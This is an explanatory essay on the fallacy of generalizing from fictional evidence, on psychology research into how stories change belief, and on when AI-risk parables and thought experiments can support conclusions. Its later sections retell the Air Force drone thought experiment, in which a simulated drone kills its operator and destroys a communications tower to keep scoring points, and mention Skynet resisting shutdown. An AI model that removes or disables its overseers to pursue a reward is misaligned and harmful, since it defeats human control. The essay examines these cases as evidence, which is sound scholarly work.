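# Generalizing from fictional evidence, and whether the AI safety community's own parables do it

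## What is the warning against fictional evidence?

Generalizing from fictional evidence is the error of treating an invented event as if it were an observed case and drawing conclusions from it about how the world behaves. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who co-founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Yudkowsky complained that films had shaped people's ideas about AI before any argument reached them. Writers who worry about AI have since relied on invented cases of their own, and critics have asked whether the complaint applies to those too. The invented cases include parables, which are short stories told to make a general point, and thought experiments, which are imagined cases used to work out what follows from given assumptions.

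*The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) opens with how people respond when Yudkowsky brings up advanced AI. More than half the time, they mention the *Terminator* films (a military computer starts a nuclear war), *The Matrix* (machines keep people in capsules and feed them a simulated world) or Isaac Asimov's law-abiding robots. He replies that he tries to avoid the logical fallacy of generalizing from fictional evidence. Some people laugh, while others defend the example, arguing that it involves no mistake because nobody claims the film is true. He wrote the essay for this second group because their defence sounds reasonable. Later in the essay, he admits that he deliberately made an error in the opening by calling *The Matrix* an "example", since none of it happened.

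The phrase is older than the essay. A glossary entry on LessWrong, the community blog on rationality that Yudkowsky later helped to found, traces it to a 2003 talk but does not name the talk. The entry's revision history at LessWrong (2009) shows that a contributor, Yoav Ravid, added this credit only in November 2021. The most likely candidate is "Predicting the Future", a keynote Yudkowsky gave to the New York Transhumanist Association in February 2003, perhaps at the New York University symposium that Hughes (2002) had announced for that month in *WTA News December 16, 2002*. Only the title and the year support this guess. The other talks on his calendar fit less well. The programme for the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend* (2003) lists his off-the-record talk in May on self-improving software, and the abstract of his June talk at Yale, which Hughes (2003) circulated in *Papers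 at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale*, does not mention fiction.

The glossary defines the fallacy as drawing real-world conclusions from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". Readers know the statements are invented, but they can more easily forget that the writer also selected them.

### Stories and forecasts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated that selection in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, which Yudkowsky quotes. Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilization to take its place. He thought such an ending might be much more probable than one in which human heroes fight off monsters or robot warriors, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Anyone who estimated humanity's chances by counting film endings would therefore be measuring what audiences pay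 to see. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay offered Poul Anderson's short story "Murphy's Hall" as a near exception, and added that it has seldom been reprinted.

Writers in science fiction disagree about how far they are forecasting. Cory Doctorow, in the science fiction magazine *Locus* (2007), held that an imagined future carries the present-day biases of its author, and read Asimov's *Foundation* as something like the New Deal. Gary Westfahl, also in *Locus*, attributed successes such as Jules Verne's submarine to the law of averages, since a literature that makes thousands of predictions will get a few right. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer took the other side in *Looking Forward* (2013), calling the trade extrapolation, the routine extension of known information. He may well be right about how a novelist arrives at a premise, but the novelist still has to decide what happens next, and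 a plausible premise can lead to many different stories.

Yudkowsky thinks even a careful viewer who knows all this can't correct for it by striking out the heroic ending and keeping the rest, because even an author with no interest in selling tickets has to pick a single outcome at every turn. An honest forecaster can use a probability distribution, which lists many possible outcomes and gives each a share of belief, with the shares adding up to one. A storyteller can't write "I don't know" and move on, even when the characters don't know what comes next. To show why, Yudkowsky wrote a few lines of a story that keeps its outcomes uncertain, in which Bob Merkelthud creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%, unless he is really Susan Wifflefoofer.

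A reader objected that he had once let the rules of a role-playing game decide the events of a story. Yudkowsky answered that it makes no difference how the author arrives at an event. An analyst who sees a 60% chance of a rising stock market needs to be able to report that probability. If the analyst instead rolls a ten-sided die, gets a seven and announces that the market will fall, the probability is lost. Another reader brought up Go programs that judged a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins. Enough random playouts do approximate a distribution, but a novel is only one playout, and its events are far from random.

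Years later a commenter applied the same test to Yudkowsky, pointing out that his own posts seldom contain probability distributions either, and that he had not estimated how often people commit the fallacy or how much it harms them. The missing estimate is a real gap. The objection about distributions is weaker, because an essayist can express uncertainty without numbers, by writing "perhaps" or by describing two outcomes without choosing between them.

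Yudkowsky warns that a short title such as "The Matrix" makes a story's many separate assumptions look like a single package. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that statements A, B and C are all true can't exceed the probability of A alone, because A is true whenever all three are. Big Other (2010), a site about writing, recounts the mathematician John Allen Paulos's observation that storytelling is in tension with this rule. Linked details make a character convincing, but each one makes the full description less probable.

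Five assumptions in *The Matrix* are that machines defeat humanity, keep people alive, store them in capsules, and feed them a simulated world, and that a band of rebels escapes. A generous estimate would give each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of all five would then be one in 32, or about 3%. Someone who hears only the film's title may not realize that these probabilities have to be multiplied.

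The label is useful as shorthand. One reader compared it to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of the data. "Asimov's robots" replaces a long explanation of machines that must not harm people and whose strict rules turn out to have holes. The same reader conceded that he had underestimated the noise that comes with the label.

### A hundred bits

With a label to hand, a person can ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, yes or no, and a question with two answers feels like something near an even bet. Yudkowsky's reply rests on counting evidence in bits. One bit is an amount of evidence that doubles the odds on a hypothesis, which is what an observation does if it is twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. Bits add up, so ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For *b* bits:

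posterior odds = prior odds × 2ᵇ

Yudkowsky calls the capsule future a 100-bit proposition. It is specific enough to be one among roughly 2¹⁰⁰ comparable possibilities, a number with 31 digits, so its odds before any evidence are 2⁻¹⁰⁰. As evidence comes in, the odds move like this:

| Bits of evidence so far | Odds on the hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2¹⁰⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| 50 | 1 to 2⁵⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
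| 90 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 106 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

After 98 bits of evidence the hypothesis is still unlikely, but eight more bits make it nearly certain. Almost all the work therefore goes into finding the hypothesis among its rivals, and a person who takes it from a film has skipped that work. For Yudkowsky, the work includes sorting out what one can and can't predict, widening one's margins of error, and asking which questions matter. He stated the general principle more strictly in an interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he said that anyone who holds a well-calibrated belief at 99% must have combined good enough starting probabilities with strong enough evidence. A screenwriter can't supply either of these by writing a scene.

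The figure of 100 bits is only illustrative, and nobody has measured the real number for *The Matrix*. Each detail that a person drops from a borrowed hypothesis also lowers the number of bits it needs, though Yudkowsky doesn't dwell on this. "Machines might end up with power over people" needs far fewer bits than a version with capsules and rebels. One commenter told friends to do roughly this, by imagining *The Matrix*, thinking about it for five minutes, and taking out the ridiculous parts.

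### Remembering what never happened

A person who starts from a film also accepts its terms of debate. Yudkowsky compares this to a debate over gun control, in which no spokesman for gun owners wants the host to introduce him as a "shooting freak". Someone with *The Matrix* in mind pictures robot armies and a long war, and asks who will win. He is unlikely to ask how many different kinds of mind the
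words "artificial intelligence" could cover, or how much depends on the starting conditions. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or like *A.I.*, though they never told him it would resemble *2001*. He thought the question was as loaded as asking whether to cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. A reader suggested answering "No" to the journalists' question.

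Yudkowsky thinks people treat films as historical cases to weigh alongside others, even though hardly anyone literally believes them. In the *Terminator* story, nuclear war begins on August 29, 1997, and he points out that people who had seen the films did not spend that day in fallout shelters. Yet he thinks they behave as if they had watched the events happen on another planet much like Earth. When a very smart AI is mentioned, someone asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the same tone they might use to ask about a nuclear war on Alpha Centauri.

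The habit behind this is the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Yudkowsky assumed that a two-hour film would trigger it and cited no experiment on films, though psychologists have run experiments on how stories change belief.

Yudkowsky once caught himself generalizing from fictional evidence. He was discussing whether brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a brain directly to a machine, would make people much more intelligent, when someone remarked that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to think so. The evidence was that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced of the travellers in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't all that powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then wondered what he was saying, since neither Tunç nor the hardware exists.

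Yudkowsky decided that he could properly have said only that Vinge had chosen to depict Tunç in that condition, for reasons that might or might not reflect Vinge's best forecast. This wording concedes that an author's choice can carry some weight as a sign of what a perhaps well-informed person believes. How much depends on how differently Vinge would have written the character had he believed the opposite. If the plot needed a weakened traveller either way, Tunç is no evidence of Vinge's beliefs. A later commenter argued that the original protest was better than Yudkowsky allowed, because the remark was about Vinge's opinion, and the damage Vinge wrote into the plot does explain why Tunç's weakness reveals little about that opinion. That seems right. The mistake is to go on to infer what the devices would do from what Vinge thinks.

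People also form categories from fictional examples. Someone who sees three zebras forms the category "zebra" and expects the fourth to run fast, which works well with real animals. The Borg of *Star Trek* are people fused with machines, and a viewer who has watched three of them expects any human with a brain-computer interface to be cold and uncompassionate, with a heavy mechanical walk. Yudkowsky calls this a racial stereotype with no evidence behind it. The journalists he had in mind knew that *Star Trek* was not a prophecy, but they still wondered whether the future would contain Borg instead of asking how anyone knows that linking minds by computer makes people less nice. Three Borg also don't count as three separate observations, because one production designed them all to match.

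Yudkowsky distinguishes this from a related mistake, arguing from imaginary evidence. Someone who makes it uses his own theory, rather than another person's story, to predict what a test would show, and then counts the prediction as evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky's example is a man who has never been to the end of a rainbow but is sure he would find a pot of gold there, and treats that prediction as proof that he was right.

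Suppose someone gives a theory a 50% chance of being true, and a test would come out positive with probability 90% if the theory is true and 30% if it is false. A positive result, which has a 60% chance overall, would raise his estimate to 75%. A negative result, which has a 40% chance, would lower it to 12.5%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, so his current estimate already takes both results into account. If he vividly imagines the positive result and moves to 75%, he is treating an imagined result as evidence. Yudkowsky describes this as the mirror image of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to think they could have predicted it.

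Yudkowsky thinks the worst harm is that people who use other authors' imaginations stop using their own, which has little to do with probability. He quotes Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* on a student who could write nothing about her town because she remembered nothing about it worth repeating. One reader laughed at his use of another author's book to make this point, and hoped the irony was deliberate.

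### Beyond Hollywood

By January 2008, Jim Fehlinger had complained that hard-core futurists dismissed all science fiction, and presumably all fiction, as an irrational way to reason about the future. His comment opens the blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), and the blogger took him to mean Yudkowsky among others. The complaint overstates Yudkowsky's essay, which objected to a kind of inference and allowed an author's choices some weight. But Fehlinger was right that the warning applies to fiction in general. Although Yudkowsky's examples come mostly from the screen, his own lapse involved a novel, and he never mentions budgets or studios among his reasons.

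They apply equally to a parable invented by a worried researcher. The well-known paperclip maximizer, for example, is an imagined AI that pursues making paperclips at the expense of everything else. Whoever tells that story has chosen one of many possible futures to make a point, and passes it on under a memorable two-word name. A listener who has met three such invented machines can form a category from them as easily as from three Borg. If the teller presents the story as a thought experiment and claims only what follows from stated assumptions, the teller isn't using fiction as evidence, though listeners may still treat it as evidence.

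One of the essay's first readers asked whether a writer on AI could cite *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel about an AI whose moral programming breaks down in conditions its designer hadn't considered, if the writer presented it as only one possible outcome. Another reader thought this might sometimes be worth doing, but expected the story's vividness to raise people's estimates of that risk as well as make it clearer. He had seen the opposite effect at his own talk on self-replicating killing machines, where some of the audience took the danger less seriously than more ordinary threats to human survival.

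Yudkowsky's essay also contains an imagined scenario that a reader could mistake for evidence. He contrasts the robot armies of *The Matrix* with "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers" to show what the film leaves out. Nobody has observed that either. A reader who expected AI to win by nanotechnology because of this sentence would be treating it as the journalists treated *Star Trek*.

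## Does fiction change what people believe?

Fiction does change what people believe, but the average change is modest. Labelling a story as fiction does little to prevent it. Yudkowsky made the more specific claim that films affect how likely people think events are, through the availability heuristic. Psychologists have tested parts of this claim, mostly with stories unrelated to AI.

One of the older studies, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), used no story. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them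 more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game but did not change their predictions of the team's season record.

Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the event they had imagined, and their answers were no different from the other students'. This counts against the rival theory that people come to expect an event by inventing causes for it. Making the event easier to picture seems to be enough. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found a similar effect on both belief and action. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

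### Murder at the mall

A film or a novel presents events that its audience would otherwise have to imagine for themselves. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) studied how absorbed readers become in a story, which psychologists call transportation. They gave students a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. The students then rated their absorption on a 15-item questionnaire, and estimated how often people are stabbed to death in the United States and how likely such a death is at an Ohio mall.

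Among the 97 students in the first experiment, the more absorbed half gave higher estimates of violence than the less absorbed half, by about 0.4 standard deviations. In the next two experiments, with 69 and 274 students, the gap was about 0.3 standard deviations. These results come close to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because the students were judging how common an event is after reading about a single instance of it.

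The comparison is only a correlation, and people who already expect violence might become more absorbed in a story about it. Green and Brock checked this with 50 more students, who had stated their beliefs weeks before reading. Those earlier beliefs did not predict absorption. The more absorbed readers did change their minds more, but the changes Green and Brock reported were about psychiatric patients and whether the world is just, not how common violence is.

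Their fourth experiment, with 258 students, manipulated absorption directly. The story was about a boy and his dog who are stranded on an iceberg without food and refuse to kill each other. Some students read it normally, while others hunted for words too difficult for a ten-year-old, which made them less absorbed. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's values, such as loyalty, students who had not read it averaged 4.50, the word hunters 4.65 and the normal readers 4.86. Absorption therefore seems to cause some of the change, at least for values, but the experiment did not measure whether readers came to think starvation on icebergs was more common.

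Green and Brock also varied what they told readers about the source. In the mall experiments, some students received the text laid out as a newspaper report and others as a short story from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group the text was a physician's dream. The label made no difference to how absorbed readers were and almost none to their beliefs.

Many students in the first three experiments had forgotten the label by the end, so those experiments may have been a poor test of its effect. In the fourth, students had to state before reading whether the story was fact or fiction, and nearly all of them remembered. The story still had the same effect under either label. But the mall murder really happened, so students who learned from it under the fiction label were learning from a real event.

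### False facts

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) ran three experiments in which people read short stories containing claims about the world, some correct and some plainly false, and then took a general knowledge test. Readers used the stories to answer the questions, and gave wrong answers that people who had not read the stories rarely gave. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect.

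The readers knew they were drawing on the stories, but reading a claim in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when the claim was false.

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky guessed that people would have trouble undoing a film's influence even with deliberate concentration. Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested something similar in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). Warning students that the stories contained errors did not make them rely on those errors less, and neither did giving them stories written for younger readers, which should have left them more attention for checking. Requiring students to press a key each time they noticed an error reduced their reliance on the errors but did not eliminate it.

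Knowing the right answer beforehand doesn't fully protect readers either. *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) described the effect as robust even when an error contradicts a well-known fact. *Learning facts from fiction* (Marsh, Balota and Roediger) reported it in healthy older adults as well. A general reminder that a story is invented is therefore a weak defence, and it is better to check the story's claims one at a time.

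### Two weeks later

If people remember a story's content longer than they remember where it came from, its influence might grow with time. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested this on 81 people in Cologne. Fifty-eight read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping, in which the characters make eight true and eight false factual claims. There were two versions of the story, and the second reversed which claims were true. For example, one version might say that exercise strengthens the heart and lungs, and the other that it weakens them. The other 23 people read an unrelated story as a baseline.

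Half of the participants rated their agreement with the facts immediately, and the other half about two weeks later. On a nine-point scale, with higher scores for more accurate beliefs, their averages differed from the baseline like this:

| When asked | Facts the story stated correctly | Facts the story stated falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.00 | −0.34 |
| After two weeks | +0.15 | −0.61 |

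The gap between the two kinds of fact widened from 0.34 points to 0.76, which Appel and Richter call a sleeper effect. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the remaining variation in answers that a factor accounts for, rose from .07 to .28.

The experiment gives good reason to think that false beliefs picked up from a story can last two weeks, but only weak reason to think that they grow stronger. Part of the widening came from facts the story had stated correctly. For the false claims, the drop from −0.34 to −0.61 is only about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it. Different people also answered at the two times, with 29 readers in each group.

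Other researchers have since averaged the results of many such experiments in meta-analyses. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found a correlation of .17 between exposure to a narrative and beliefs that agree with it, across 37 results and 7,376 people. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on film, television and radio. It found that audiences shifted their beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations compared with people who received no message or an unrelated one. That would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 62nd.

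In *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) pooled 14 studies to test whether a story persuades better than a plain message on the same subject. Each study measured the effect both immediately and later.

| Meta-analysis | Compared with | Effect on beliefs (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Control group | 0.35 (converted from r = .17) |
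| Rahmani and colleagues | No message, or an unrelated one | 0.32 |
| Oschatz and Marker, immediately | Non-narrative message | 0.02 |
| Oschatz and Marker, later | Non-narrative message | 0.11 |

Neither of the last two figures is reliably different from zero. Stories had a small advantage on attitudes and intentions, which brought the overall figures to 0.14 immediately and 0.16 later, but that advantage didn't grow with time. This doesn't quite refute Appel and Richter, who compared their story with an unrelated one. If stories and plain messages both gained influence equally over time, the difference between them would stay the same.

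Rahmani and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay. The pooled evidence therefore supports the claim that the effects last better than the claim that they grow. They also found that productions made to entertain influenced people about as much as those made to persuade, and that effects were smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories and online experiments. Most of their studies concerned health or prejudice, so the average effect may not apply to forecasts about technology.

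Stories don't seem to have a special power to change beliefs. In health campaigns, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics moved beliefs more than stories did. This weakens the idea that fiction is uniquely corrupting, but most of Yudkowsky's complaint still stands, because a screenwriter can shift an audience's beliefs as a lecturer does, but without having the reasons a lecturer can be asked for.

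### Killer robots

Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* also relied on priming, the idea that brief exposure to something changes a person's next thoughts or actions without the person noticing. He wrote that a glimpse of a single word can strongly influence probability estimates, and asked how much more harm a two-hour film might do. Research on single-word priming has since held up poorly.

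In the best-known case, Bargh, Chen and Burrows reported in 1996 that students who had worked with words related to old age walked more slowly afterwards. The effects were very large, at 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations, but each experiment had only 30 participants. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that a 1998 attempt by Dijksterhuis and colleagues found effects of only 0.25 and 0.29, too small to distinguish from chance, and that Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in 2012.

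Those experiments measured walking speed, so their failure doesn't directly refute a claim about probability estimates, but it does make "demonstrated strong influence" sound too confident. The argument about films doesn't need that claim, because the experiments on stories are better evidence and don't depend on single words.

Political scientists have tried something like priming with science fiction. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They published the study in 2018 and summarized it for Good Authority, a political science site. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also varied the question order, asking half of the sample about the science fiction films and series they had seen first, and the other half about the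 weapons first.

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed when the film questions came first. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that the "killer robot" label did not change support for a ban. When she and Young asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections.

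Young and Carpenter's experiment can't establish their conclusion that films may matter little to the general public's views on such weapons. Asking someone about *The Terminator* tests the effect of a reminder, not of having watched the film or grown up with jokes about it. Images from such films also reach people who have never seen them, through stock photographs and memes, so an unexposed comparison group is hard to find. The result for devoted viewers may instead overstate the films' influence, because people who worry about robots may choose to watch more films about them.

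The same problem affects surveys about AI in general. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a nationally representative panel to test whether watching science fiction correlates with attitudes toward AI. Such a correlation can't show whether the viewing came before the attitudes.

None of these experiments gave readers a parable about AI risk, such as the paperclip maximizer, and then measured their beliefs. The closest evidence supports opposite guesses about the result. A parable of a few sentences leaves little time for absorption, and its teller usually makes the point openly, which invites readers to argue back. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found no significant effect for printed stories, though it did for recorded ones. But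 people in the field hear the same few parables many times, and repetition strengthened the effect in Marsh and colleagues' experiments. Calling a parable a thought experiment may also protect readers no better than calling a story fiction.

### Tanks and drones

A story can mislead people more completely when it is no longer labeled as fiction. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky told a story in which researchers for the US Army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks among trees. The network correctly classified every photograph they had held back for testing, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on other photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize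 the weather.

Yudkowsky added in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal, because he couldn't find a first-hand report. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen later collected many versions, going back to 1992, and found that they contradicted one another. In some, the network had learned the time of day instead of the weather. Gwern concluded that the story was probably an urban legend, which may have begun in the 1960s when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference whether something might have gone wrong in early research on recognizing tanks. If so, later tellers reported his speculation as fact.

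The footnote makes Yudkowsky's use of the story more careful than most. The danger is also real, since a network can learn any pattern that happens to separate its training examples. Gwern accepted this but thought the legend exaggerated how often it happens, and he recommended using documented cases. The story can illustrate the problem, but it doesn't count as an instance of it without a real network.

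The second story began as a hypothesis and was reported as news within days. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but whose human operator could forbid a strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator's orders kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalized it for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send the orders.

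The society published his account under a heading about whether Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, had already arrived. News outlets around the world reported that an Air Force drone had attacked its operator in a test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

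He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He may have been right, because a system rewarded only for destroying targets would gain by removing anyone who could stop it, if it could work out how. But the news reports had led readers to believe that a real system had found this strategy during a test. Readers who became more worried for that reason had made the mistake Yudkowsky calls arguing from imaginary evidence, though they had no way of knowing it.

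## When can an invented case support a conclusion?

Colonel Hamilton's drone never attacked anyone, but people can still use the story honestly. Someone who has already explained why a machine might resist interruption can use it to illustrate the point. It can also serve as a counterexample to the claim that no machine could ever have a reason to attack its operator. An analyst can start from stated assumptions, such as a drone that earns points only for destroyed targets, and work out what it would do. But one invented case can't show that armed drones are likely to turn on their operators.

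These four uses need different things in order to succeed:

| Use of the story | What it needs | When the 2007 warning applies |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrating a claim | An argument for the claim somewhere else, and a story that matches it | If the audience takes the illustration as support |
| Supporting a possibility claim ("this can happen") | A coherent case that fits what people already know | If "can" turns into "probably will" |
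| Deriving a result from assumptions | Stated assumptions, sound steps, and separate reasons to accept the assumptions | If a plot event stands in for an assumption or a step |
| Supporting a likelihood claim ("this is probable" or "this is common") | A fair sample of real cases, or a model that weighs the alternatives | Always, if the story is the only support |

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky objects to fictional evidence mainly because an author selects the events and has to settle on one outcome at every turn. Both objections matter for judging how probable something is, but they matter much less for claiming only that it can happen, because a hand-picked example can show that as well as any other. People often go wrong later in the conversation, when they have agreed that something is possible and start planning as if they had agreed it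 was probable.

AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, advises readers to treat films and fables as "illustrations rather than arguments". Its examples include King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. An illustration can still fail if it doesn't match the claim. Many people in the field worry about a machine that is indifferent to people, and they dislike comparisons with *The Terminator* because viewers see Skynet as malicious. Defenders of the comparison answer that Skynet fights back when humans try to switch it off, which does match the field's concerns. The two sides disagree only about how well the film fits, so neither needs it to be true.

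### Possible in what sense?

The philosopher Rachel Cooper describes a thought experiment as a series of "what if" questions that a person answers by adjusting her picture of the world. On this account, the scenario is possible if she ends up with a consistent picture and impossible if no consistent picture exists, so one good case is enough to support a claim that something is possible.

An imagined case can look consistent when it isn't. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton describes a helicopter rotor that pushes a mass *m* of air downward each second at speed *v*, which produces a lift of *mv*. Doubling the rotor's radius and halving its rate of turning moves twice as much air at half the speed, so the lift is still 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*. Someone who imagines repeating this forever ends up with an infinitely large rotor that doesn't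 turn but still produces lift. But someone who starts with a motionless rotor and keeps doubling its size finds no lift at any stage. Norton collects such pairs of opposed thought experiments and argues that any theory of how thought experiments work has to explain what went wrong in the one that fails.

Anyone who claims that something is possible should say in what sense. A story can be free of contradiction and still break the laws of physics, or obey those laws and still require abilities that no existing machine has. Someone who agrees that Hamilton's drone story contains no contradiction hasn't agreed that any particular drone could work out what a communications tower is for.

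### Turning the knobs

In 1980 the philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for a thought experiment that works mainly by prompting an intuitive judgement. He was criticizing John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Dennett objected that readers picture a clerk shuffling slips of paper and overlook how enormous and complicated the instructions would have to be.

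Dennett thought intuition pumps could be useful, and he used many of his own. His advice, which he credited to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, was to vary every detail of the case, like turning all the knobs on a device, and see whether the intuition survives. One of his examples is a jailer who waits until the prisoners are asleep, unlocks every door and leaves them all open for hours. Most people feel that the prisoners have no real chance to leave. If one prisoner lies awake and hears the locks turn, the judgement changes for that prisoner, so it must have depended on what the prisoners knew.

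The same exercise shows which details of the drone story matter. Suppose a faulty radio, instead of a human operator, keeps blocking the strikes. The drone would have the same reason to get rid of the radio, so the result doesn't depend on hostility to humans. But if the drone can choose only which missile site to fire at, it can't attack the operator, however many points it would gain. The result therefore depends on the range of actions the drone can take, which people who tell the story seldom mention.

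An intuition may be wrong even if it stays the same no matter how the details of the case change. For centuries people found it obvious that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, whatever the bodies were made of.

### Galileo's cannonball

Galileo attacked the belief that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones with a thought experiment that James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, considers the most beautiful ever devised. Suppose the belief is true, and someone ties a light musket ball to a heavy cannonball. The pair is heavier than the cannonball alone, so it should fall faster. But the slower musket ball should also hold the cannonball back, so the pair should fall more slowly. It can't do both, and the contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed.

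Brown, a philosopher, thinks Galileo learned a law of nature here without relying on experience. Galileo used no new observations, and Brown points out that the result isn't a truth of logic either, since bodies might have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour. Brown explains this knowledge by appealing to Platonism, the view that abstract objects exist independently of people and outside space and time. If mathematicians can perceive numbers with the mind's eye, and laws of nature are abstract objects too, then a thought experimenter may sometimes perceive a law in the same way.

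Norton holds that thought experiments are ordinary arguments told as stories. They start from beliefs people already hold about the world, often unstated, and draw out the consequences. A person is justified in believing the result only as far as the written-out argument supports it. His evidence is that he has managed to rewrite every scientific thought experiment he has examined as an argument.

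Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, tests the two views on a case that can mislead people into concluding that moving objects don't really shrink. According to special relativity, they do shrink, in the direction of their motion. In the thought experiment, a worker cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly the same length. The rod then flies toward the slot at an angle while staying parallel to it. For an observer on the plate, the rod has shrunk and passes through easily. For an observer on the rod, the slot is moving and has shrunk, so the rod seems unable to pass.

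The mistake is an unstated assumption that the rod and the slot are parallel for both observers. Under relativity, they are tilted relative to each other for an observer moving with the rod, which lets the rod pass through. Norton found the mistake by listing the premises. Brown reserves direct perception for a few thought experiments that destroy one theory and establish another, but the rod and slot seem to do that too. Brown answers that people trust their eyesight even though it also errs. Norton replies that people at least know something about how eyes work, while nobody has even a rudimentary account of how a person would perceive a law of nature.

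Brown's best objection is that a rewritten argument may not be what convinced anyone. People judge which of two men is bigger by looking at their shapes, even if counting their molecules would always give the same answer. Brown has shown audiences of mathematicians a picture that proves a formula for the sum 1 + 2 + … + *n*, and asked whether they see the standard step-by-step proof in it. About half say they do.

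This leaves open what goes on in a thinker's head, which Norton admits is partly a matter for psychologists. Norton has the better case on justification, and Brown's own remark about colour supports it. Tying two red balls together doesn't make a redder ball, so Galileo's reasoning works only if whatever sets the speed adds up when bodies are joined, as weight does and colour doesn't. That is a premise about the world, which people can draw from past experience. The reasoning also assumes that air makes no difference, but Brown notes that real cannonballs dropped through air land before musket balls.

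Someone telling a parable about AI doesn't need to settle the dispute over thought experiments. Brown gives special status to only a few of them and allows that even those can mislead. A story about a machine that behaves badly is not a plausible candidate for that status, so whoever tells it should be able to write out its premises and say where each one came from.

### What an author's choice reveals

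The events in a story never happened, but somebody did write it, and that fact can be evidence. Yudkowsky allowed as much when he discussed Vernor Vinge's weakened time traveller. The weight of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the author's choice was if a claim is true with how probable it was if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(author writes the story, if the claim is true) ÷ P(author writes the story, if the claim is false)

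posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

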